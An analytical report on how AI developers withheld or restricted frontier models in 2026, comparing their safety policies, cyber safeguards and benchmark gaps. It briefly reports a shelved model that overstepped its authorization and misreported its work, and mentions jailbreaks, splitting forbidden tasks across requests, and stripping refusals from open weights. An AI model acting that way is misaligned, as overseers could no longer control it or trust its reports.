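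On 16 April, nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and published a chart showing that it trailed Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, the chart also showed Opus 4.7 outperforming OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a number of benchmarks. Anthropic could therefore still sell a competitive model while withholding its best one.

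Anthropic also used Opus 4.7 to test new safeguards against cyberattacks, and said that the lessons would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models. Testing the safeguards on a weaker model first is sensible, because anyone who gets around them gains less. But the test can't show how hard people will try to get around them on a stronger model, where they would gain more.

Anthropic released the model broadly on 9 June, splitting it into two products. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5. Like the later 5.2 pair, the two share a base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the way Fable limits its users unprecedented. That is slightly overstated, since OpenAI had already offered vetted security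 experts looser filters in December 2025.

Anthropic has kept the arrangement through two updates, apart from the government-ordered suspension in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company made Fable 5.1 generally available and gave Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Version 5.2 followed in November. According to Denar.mk, chosen partners had already been using a preview of Fable 5.2 for some time, so access to even the public model was restricted at first.

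Within the week, Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS. The top model on the index was then available for anyone to buy.

#### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5.2 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (a trial attack on a system). Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Help Net Security reports that the safeguards also check for patterns across several requests. This matters because an attacker can split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless.

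*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blogger's summary of the launch on legost.in, says that in June Opus 4.8 replaced Fable in every sensitive area, including biology, chemistry and distillation, and that Fable is supposed to tell users when the switch happens. If that summary is right, Anthropic has since given the public more capable help with biology, because a newer model now answers the requests that Fable is still blocked from answering.

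The blocks appear to make little difference to ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done by typing commands, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the unblocked Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. It publishes hacking scores only for unblocked models. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off.

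#### How organisations get the unblocked version

Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's page describes who may apply but not what an applicant has to prove, so outsiders can't judge how hard it would be for a front company to be approved. The cyber programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two cheaper public models with their own blocks, so approval unlocks hacking skills across much of Anthropic's range.

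After Anthropic approves a customer, it keeps their Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It is also building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated checks on records held on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, eligible cyber customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing may keep that agreement, so Anthropic would have no stored conversations to review if one of them misused Mythos 5.2 today.

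Anthropic also limited the 5.2 models' gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as writing faster code for AI chips and improving the design of language models. According to the company's announcement, as reported by Help Net Security, the models perform roughly level with Opus 5.5 in these skills, and their general coding ability did not suffer. Because Anthropic set these limits during training, they apply to every user, and no verification programme can lift them.

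### OpenAI: a public flagship and a separate hacking model

OpenAI responded to the Mythos announcement within the month by offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its flagship for security work, to vetted customers and, on 23 April, releasing the more capable GPT-5.5 to the public. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, according to OpenAI's release list, after the preview for government-approved customers. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity.

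OpenAI warned about the next model, Astra, on 7 August, unusually soon after testing it. It wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model, and to improve the encryption and protection of the model's weights.

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Members of Daybreak, its programme for security customers, got access first. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans came next, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access. On 7 October, OpenAI announced "GPT-6" for everyone in ChatGPT, but the entry in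 its release list does not mention Astra.

#### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg (2026). Anthropic had feared what customers would do with Mythos, whereas OpenAI feared what Astra would do while working for a customer with honest aims.

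Customers did not lose much, because on 29 September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model of the same generation that it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI also briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

#### GPT-6 Cyber and the two Daybreak tiers

GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's counterpart to Mythos, but it is a separate model from the public GPT-6 Astra, whereas Mythos 5.2 is the public model without the blocks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports. Someone who tricks Astra into dropping its refusals would therefore still have the weaker model for most cyber tasks.

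OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all classed as high severity by Mozilla, which makes Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of these kernel flaws were previously unknown.

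Daybreak has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for customers whose authorised work includes attacking systems. The tiers differ a lot in practice. ETV Bharat reported that on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacks over a network, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers in its Red tier, with plans to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. It opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to the whole tier the same day. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber must meet extra identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

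Some security researchers complain that the Blue limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is persuasive if those models are good enough for the job, and less so the further they trail GPT-6 Cyber.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra

Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a tool for office work and science. It reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at 5% of the cost.

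Both models are also very good at hacking. OpenAI tested them on flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Sol, the everyday model, succeeded in 50.5%. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

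In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the two models as the most capable it has released for cybersecurity tasks. Taken literally, this means they surpass GPT-6 Cyber. If so, the head start in raw ability that OpenAI gave its vetted customers lasted less than two weeks, and since then only safeguards have limited how ChatGPT subscribers can use OpenAI's strongest released model for hacking.

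OpenAI tightened those safeguards because, in early tests, both new models had resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) less well than GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's own account, the default limits on risky requests are so strict that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Mowshowitz judges that the stricter limits only partly fixed the weakness to jailbreaks.

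### Google: a two-week head start

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September without giving a date for a public release. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, the first users came through Fairwind, a programme in which Google vets an organisation, limits access to approved teams within it and forbids partners to resell or share that access.

Google released Argon to the public on 13 October. In the company's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) declares it available for everyone, meaning developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In the Gemini app, however, only AI Pro and Ultra subscribers had access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

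Google followed the same procedure with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it built for long programming jobs and security work. It gave the model to some of the defenders in Fairwind on 28 October while it was still testing the model's safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). On 10 November, Google released it to paying developers and to Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month in the United States.

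Both previews lasted exactly 13 days. Google says it used the second one to gather feedback and strengthen its safety measures. Two cases are few, but their length would probably have varied more if it had depended on test results, so the preview looks like a standard stage in a launch plan. The longer wait for Argon came earlier and should not be counted as caution. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), reported months of delays and a leadership shake-up at Google DeepMind.

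Carbon may be the year's most permissive release in cybersecurity. Newsbricks reports that it scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing exploits. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gives only to vetted penetration testers and similar professionals, scored 48.5% on a benchmark of the same name. The two companies may have run the test differently, and a developer can turn off safeguards for a benchmark that it keeps on for customers. Which requests the public version of Carbon refuses matters much more than a six-point lead, but neither Newsbricks nor Khaleej Times reports this.

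### Why the developers held models back

The companies say they withhold models because the models are dangerous. Observers have suggested other possible reasons, including the cost of running the models and the publicity gained by withholding them. Developers also have an interest in keeping rivals from copying their work. These explanations could all be true, and the reason may differ from one restriction to another.

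#### Danger

Anthropic says it split Fable and Mythos because people could misuse the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. The restrictions fit that reason, since Anthropic sells anyone access to nearly everything the model can do but blocks the areas where misuse could do the most damage.

Some outside evidence also suggests that the hacking skills are real. Mozilla classed the 81 Firefox flaws as serious and began to fix them. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws as Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans. Both companies chose these partners and publicised the results, so the evidence is not fully independent, but a browser maker has little reason to invent flaws in its own browser.

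#### Cost and scarce computing power

In April, users complained that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, and some guessed that Anthropic was moving scarce computing power to Mythos. Axios reports that Anthropic denied making any changes for that purpose. The denial was about Opus, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have served Mythos Preview to millions of people that month.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model and have the same price, $8 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. A Mythos customer should therefore cost Anthropic about as much to serve as a Fable customer, so cost can't explain why Anthropic vets customers for only one of them. It may still explain part of the earlier wait from April to June.

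The simplest explanation for the limits on free users is that the models are expensive to run. OpenAI kept Astra from its free tier and cheapest plan, and Google put Carbon behind a $100 subscription with daily limits in its search product. A $100 fee would not stop a criminal gang, though payment does leave a trail that may help to identify an abuser.

#### Publicity

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity, and Anthropic spent 2026 preparing to list its shares. It weakened at least one of its claims in a footnote. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for finding software flaws because the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in a test. But as Mediasat points out, Anthropic adds in a footnote that on its other evaluations, the model's ability to find flaws is roughly on par with that of Opus 5.5.

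Developers can get attention without withholding a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might come to see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI was about to sell the model to most of its subscribers. Publicity probably affects how companies describe a restriction more than whether they impose one.

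#### Protection against copying

Anthropic says that rivals distil Claude on an industrial scale, and CNA reports a similar complaint from OpenAI. A withheld model is much harder to copy because few people can collect its answers.

However, this motive doesn't fit what Anthropic restricted. A rival that wants to copy Claude would mostly want its general skill at programming and office work, which customers pay for, and Anthropic sells that skill in Fable. To protect it, Anthropic uses technical defences that it says cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. One defence stops users from editing Claude's earlier messages to draw out its hidden reasoning.

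Concern about copying could explain some of the delay before June, since Fable 5 had a block on distillation from its first day. It may also have contributed to the decision to limit the 5.2 models' skill at AI research. Based on Anthropic's policy, the expected reason for that limit is that it slows a possible runaway in AI progress, but it also denies competitors a useful research assistant.

#### What would tell the explanations apart

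Internal records from April 2026 would settle the question of cost. They would show how many chips each Mythos request needed and how many Anthropic had to spare. Without them, an outsider can check whether releases follow the opening of new data centres or the completion of new safeguards. Anthropic tried out blocks on Opus 4.7 eight weeks before Fable 5, which suggests that the release followed safeguards, although the company could have been adding chips at the same time.

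A developer worried about danger should hold a model back when its tests go badly, even if the delay hurts its business. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this. OpenAI held back a flagship update for almost two months, while competing with Anthropic for business customers, over a fault that made the company look bad. That is hard to explain as advertising. A sceptic could answer that a model that ignores its instructions is a poor product, and that any software company would have delayed it.

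Independent evaluators could help test whether developers withhold models for publicity by trying those models with the blocks off and publishing results that the developer hasn't chosen. Finding models that a company withheld without telling anybody would also help, but those are hard to count. Preventing copying would be a more plausible motive if a developer withheld a model that was excellent at ordinary work and harmless at hacking and biology. None of the models in the table fits that description.

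On present evidence, danger best explains both the split between Mythos and Fable and the restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber. It is less clear why the public had no Mythos-class model at all for nine weeks. Anthropic needed time to build the blocks, but it may well have needed the chips too.

### Where conduct differed from the written policies

Anthropic was stricter than its policy required. The policy has no threshold for hacking, but Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview over that ability and then built a permanent system of blocks and vetting around it. It also held down the 5.2 models' skill at AI research, which the policy didn't require. The policy does cover the biology blocks, because Anthropic plans to keep at least its present protections. Handing blocked biology questions to a newer Opus and blocking fewer of them could count as either keeping or relaxing those protections, and the policy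 doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check.

Google's framework doesn't require that security workers get a model first, so the two Fairwind previews went beyond it in that respect. The previews don't show whether Google had accepted a safety case for either model. Google described Carbon as state of the art at exploiting software flaws, which makes it a likely candidate for the critical level in hacking. Carbon was on sale 13 days after its preview began.

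OpenAI did more than its 2025 framework required in some places and less in others. It rated the GPT-6.2 models Critical although none of them had broken into a fully protected target in Irregular's evaluation, a result it could have cited to keep the rating at High. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour for which the framework sets no specific release test. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released outside the company at the High level for self-improvement. At that level the framework mainly requires protection against theft, but OpenAI also evaluated the model's behaviour before expanding its use inside the company and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model mid-task.

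On hacking, OpenAI was looser than a plain reading of its framework would suggest. It paused only part of the work on Astra and had the model on sale within a month of the first warning. By 17 November it had released three Critical-rated models to paying subscribers: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In practice, OpenAI now sells such models with tighter blocks. The framework leaves room for this, but a reader of the 2025 text would have expected development to stop at that level.

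## Which developers have looser policies, and how far behind they are

OpenAI could in principle count as a looser developer, because by mid-November 2026 it was selling its subscribers three models that it had rated Critical for hacking. The more usual candidates are Meta, xAI and the companies, most of them Chinese, that publish their models' weights. To put the strongest model in public hands, one of them would need both a looser policy and a model stronger than any other developer's.

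### Meta

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025, but it sells its strongest current models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as a service that it controls. In April 2026 it issued a second version of its safety framework, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as significantly more rigorous than the first.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI. Before a release, Meta tests a version of the model that usually has no safeguards yet. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it to one of three levels:

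- **Moderate or lower.** The model could not substantially contribute to any of the disaster scenarios that Meta has drawn up. Meta may release it.
- **High.** A release could substantially contribute to one of the scenarios. Meta may release the model only once safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical.** Further development could itself contribute to a disaster, or a release could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't reduce that risk in the form of release it has planned. Meta may continue development only if the risk is at an acceptable level.

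In one of the hacking scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. The hypothetical model used to compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google breaks into many well-defended systems without help, so it would very probably fit that description and count as at least High. If it were rated no higher than High, Meta could sell it with safeguards. Meta's text is therefore stricter on hacking than Anthropic's, which has no threshold for it, and looser than OpenAI's, which calls for a halt in development.

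Two phrases give Meta extra room at the Critical level. Once a rival sells a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model no longer "uniquely" enables anything. Read that way, the phrase is a competitor clause, a passage that makes a developer's requirements depend on what rivals do. Meta also promises to protect a Critical model's weights from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a limit it doesn't attach to the High level.

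Either of the two executives who assign the level can also approve the release. The board oversees compliance, and outside experts take part where Meta thinks it appropriate. Meta may still publish weights under these rules, but for a High model it would have to show that the risk stays moderate even after outsiders have retrained the model not to refuse, which is hard to show. By October Meta was citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so some of the details may have changed.

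#### What Meta published, and when

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk of its first Muse model acceptable. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigned the same risk levels to a version that reasons more deeply. The next model, Muse Spark 1.1, reached the High level in tests without safeguards. Meta released it in July after concluding that several layers of safeguards had brought the risk back to moderate or lower (Meta, 2026).

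Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out a High risk in chemistry and biology for the model without safeguards, but put the risk at moderate or lower with them. Developers could buy access the same day, while Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". The framework requires Meta to publish such reports "in a timely manner", so a short delay probably complies, but customers still had the model before outsiders could check the full evidence.

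The stronger Muse Wonder Full has no programming interface for outside developers. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding product, can use the model on plans costing $50 or $200 a month. That makes it a public release, since Meta doesn't vet subscribers individually.

The testing company Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on its cybersecurity tasks in the week of the launch, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). Muse Wonder may have been the most capable model at hacking on general sale. It could also have come first by refusing less, because a model that refuses a task usually fails it, and the public versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable block a lot of cybersecurity work. Either explanation would make Meta the closest match so far to the looser rival that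 people feared in April, unless the tasks were mainly defensive. Meta says it trained the model to turn down harmful requests while still helping developers find flaws in their own code, but a model often can't tell whose code it is reading.

#### The Muse delay

Meta has held a product back at least once. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces a 15 September post in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". The delayed product was Meta's personal AI agent, as Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) makes clear, not a frontier model with a dangerous skill. A Meta vice-president described the agent's protections at length in Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026).

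An agent that works across someone's messages, calendar and documents can harm that person, and few people would subscribe to one that leaked their mail. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to wait. The delay is decent evidence that Meta will hold back a product that endangers its own customers, but much weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that serves its customers well and endangers strangers, such as one that is good at writing exploits.

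### xAI

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which now also goes by the name SpaceXAI, earned its reputation for looseness mainly in July 2025. It released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, as Fortune (2025) reported at the time. A year earlier, at a summit in Seoul, it had joined other developers in promising to disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks.

In August 2025 xAI (2025) issued a risk framework that outlined numerical thresholds it might use. The current version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, has none. It covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before xAI releases a model to the public, it must evaluate these risks and judge them acceptable with a margin of safety, but xAI decides what counts as acceptable. OpenAI's newer framework also lacks numerical thresholds, though it does define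 its tiers in words.

Several of xAI's other commitments are optional or infrequent. It "may" restrict a model's full abilities to trusted partners and government agencies. It promises a full risk assessment only once a year, and it "may" also run smaller evaluations at other times, such as when it updates a model. Between July and September 2026 it had Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on the market, so under this rule most versions could reach customers without a full assessment of their own. xAI relies on trained refusals, moderation filters and monitoring to guard against hacking. It also writes that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" without any safety training, but this belief is a poor substitute for testing.

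xAI's reporting has improved since Grok 4. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests in all four of the company's risk areas. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day xAI released the model. Five days later xAI corrected several of the card's results, including those for HackerBench, a hacking test, and MASK, a test of honesty. A card published on time with mistakes is better than no card, but anyone who relied on it to judge the model's hacking ability in those five days was using a wrong figure.

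xAI has the loosest written policy of the American developers discussed here, because its only test is whether xAI itself considers a release acceptable, and almost any release could pass. Meta's policy is stricter because it names specific disasters and requires safeguards when a model could contribute to one.

### Developers that publish their weights

METR lists twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Meta and xAI. The list doesn't include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Alibaba, or the French company Mistral. They may still have rules. The list gives version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is several versions old, so it would miss any policy adopted in 2026. A company can also test its models carefully without publishing a policy. What these six companies have released is a better guide than the list.

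Developers with looser policies have released a lot. In early November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral published those of Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. DeepSeek had already published V4.1 Flash, and Z.ai had published GLM-5.3. Moonshot first sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised the weights by 4 November, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Selling access first lets a developer watch for misuse and decide not to release the weights, but it can do neither once the weights are out.

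The Chinese developer Alibaba sold its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, only through an interface, without offering it for download, and may do the same with the newer Qwen4 Max. Together with Meta's move from Llama to Muse, this suggests that some developers stop publishing weights as their best models become more valuable. If so, fewer developers could be publishing the weights of models near the front, even without any change in law.

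An open-weight developer can be the loosest in practice, even with a strict written policy, because users can train its model to stop refusing requests even if the developer carefully tested it for a year.

### Scores on one index

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on two successive versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so it is a useful baseline for comparing other models. In September, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 46 on version 4.3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, both about 12 points behind Opus 5.5. Free Press Journal lists version 4.3 scores for Muse Wonder Full and its closed rivals. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which has harder and mostly private tests.

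| Model | Points behind Opus 5.5, version 4.3 | Points behind Opus 5.5, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 5 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 2 | At least 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 5 | 8 |
| Best open-weight model (on version 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 | 12 |

The figure for Meta on version 5 is an inference. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and that Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50.

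Two weeks after its launch, Meta's best model fell from second place, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, to sixth at best, although the model hadn't changed. One explanation is that Meta had trained towards public tests, which would help less in version 5 of the index, 60% of which uses private questions or withheld answers. But Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of skills, dropping three tests and adding one of scientific work, so Meta's model may just be weaker in the skills that now count for more. OpenAI gained ground from the same change, so harder tests alone don't explain Meta's fall.

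On 27 October, the highest-scoring models whose weights anyone could download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, at 32. They were 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model that scored 36. About a week later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. That one company's decision cut the gap between the best downloadable model and the leader from 26 points to 12.

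xAI looks closer on coding than on the general index. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored coding models together with the tools that run them. Grok 4.5 got 76, compared with 80 for the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 69 for Muse Spark 1.1.

#### What users prefer

Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, gives a flatter picture. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual formula, the chance that users prefer model A to model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

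$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In the last full week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general list with a score of 1,527 and Muse Wonder tied for third with 1,512, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, was 22nd with 1,488. By the formula, users would choose Carbon over Muse Wonder only 52% of the time and over Kimi K3 56% of the time.

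These small differences understate how far behind the followers are. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had 1,503 points on the same list, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November, had 1,502. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest flagship, is far better at long and difficult work, so the general list must barely measure the abilities that made developers restrict their models.

The gaps between models are wider on Arena's list for building web pages. Fable 5.2 led that list with a score of 1,822. It would beat Qwen4 Max, in ninth place, about 60% of the time, Kimi K3.1 Pro 69% of the time, and Grok 4.7, in 29th place, 74% of the time.

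### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to use in a forecast than a gap in points. The basic method is to count the months until an open-weight model matches a closed model's score. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) did this for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They argue that no single set of tests works for the whole period, because developers master each test within a year or two. So they divided it into three eras, chose about four benchmarks for each, set the best result in each era to 100 and averaged the scores.

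In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9. Open models passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 scored 86. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first prominent model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of it, and an updated R1 matched it in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. The third era is about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

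Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era, and they call the trend remarkably consistent. The last step fits less well, since the lag fell from 8.5 months to either 4.8 or 6, which is 56% or 71% of the earlier figure. Three eras, with starting models the researchers chose themselves, are also weak evidence for a general rule. Their estimate of the present lag, about five or six months, is more useful than the trend.

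Other estimates of the present lag are similar. Epoch AI puts it at about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked only at cyber tasks and found that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The institute's figure is more relevant to the Mythos question, because a general index can obscure how good or bad a model is at hacking. But two models are too few to show how stable the lag is.

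Interconnects gives a much longer lag, 6 to 18 months. Most of the disagreement may come from the starting point, since Interconnects counts from when a closed developer has an ability in-house and the others count from release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They guess that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, which would mean it took 114 days to get Fable 5 to the public. Adding those 114 days, nearly four months, to a lag of 4.8 to 6 months gives 8.5 to 9.7 months, well within Interconnects' range.

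The starting point matters because a developer that holds a model back loses part of its lead. If the leader waits four months to release a model, a rival six months behind the leader's laboratory is only two months behind its public product. In 2026 the waits were too short for open-weight developers to get in front. Anthropic kept a Mythos-class model from the public for nine weeks, which is shorter than the four months in this example.

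### The dispute over what the benchmarks measure

Within about a week of each other, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between open-weight and closed models had grown from 3 points to 12, and PYMNTS reported that it had narrowed again. PYMNTS was writing about the newly published weights and about finance, where Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a research benchmark. Both reports can be right, and the underlying disagreement predates them.

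Interconnects argues that open-weight developers are good at keeping pace on well-known benchmarks, while the best closed models remain much better at varied and unfamiliar work. It expects the best open models to fall further behind in overall ability. A developer that knows what a public benchmark looks like can build thousands of similar practice tasks and train its model on them by trial and reward until its score rises, but the model may not improve at much else.

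Version 5 of the index is the best evidence for this view. In April, the best open-weight models were within 3 to 6 points of the leading closed ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). On version 5's new, mostly private tests, the gap is 12 points, and it is widest on difficult science and knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and 37% on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. Most open-weight models scored below 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Similarly, SemiAnalysis staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own composite. They attribute this largely to the weakness of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better products around the model.

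The evidence on coding points the other way. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test, grades models on whether a software project's maintainer would accept their changes. 杨 reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model with published weights, scored 28% on it, while Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship, scored 25.7%. DeepSeek's model couldn't have rehearsed the test, so the result is evidence against the view that open models only memorise. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line. Customers pay to use these models, too. In August, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

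The claim that open models are far behind holds up fairly well overall but least well in programming, which is worrying because of hacking. Interconnects guesses that most of Mythos's hacking skill comes from superhuman coding, which a developer can teach with public code, though it admits that it doesn't know how much special expertise Anthropic added. It is also more optimistic about open models staying close in coding than in fields such as medicine or law. If its guess about hacking is right, an open-weight model could match Mythos at writing exploits while still being plainly worse at almost everything else.

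### What could close the distance, or widen it

#### Computing power

Meta plans to spend $145 billion on computing in 2026, about double what it spent in 2025, and it trained both Muse Wonder models at a data centre that draws around a gigawatt. Meta says its overhaul took fourteen months. Spending on that scale can bring a company that had fallen behind up to the leading group, at least on version 4.3.

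Few open-weight developers can match the leading closed models. In April, Interconnects estimated that those models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters, that Mythos might be twice as big, and that the largest open models had about 1 trillion. It warned readers not to treat these figures as fact. Bigger models are harder to train and much more expensive to run, so a developer that learned how Mythos works might still be unable to afford to train and run a similar model.

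#### Training on rivals' outputs

Distillation is the cheapest way to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model, often through ordinary-looking accounts, and records the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if possible. It then trains its own model to produce the same text. This model learns from a few worked examples a good way of solving a problem that the rival's model may have needed millions of costly attempts to discover.

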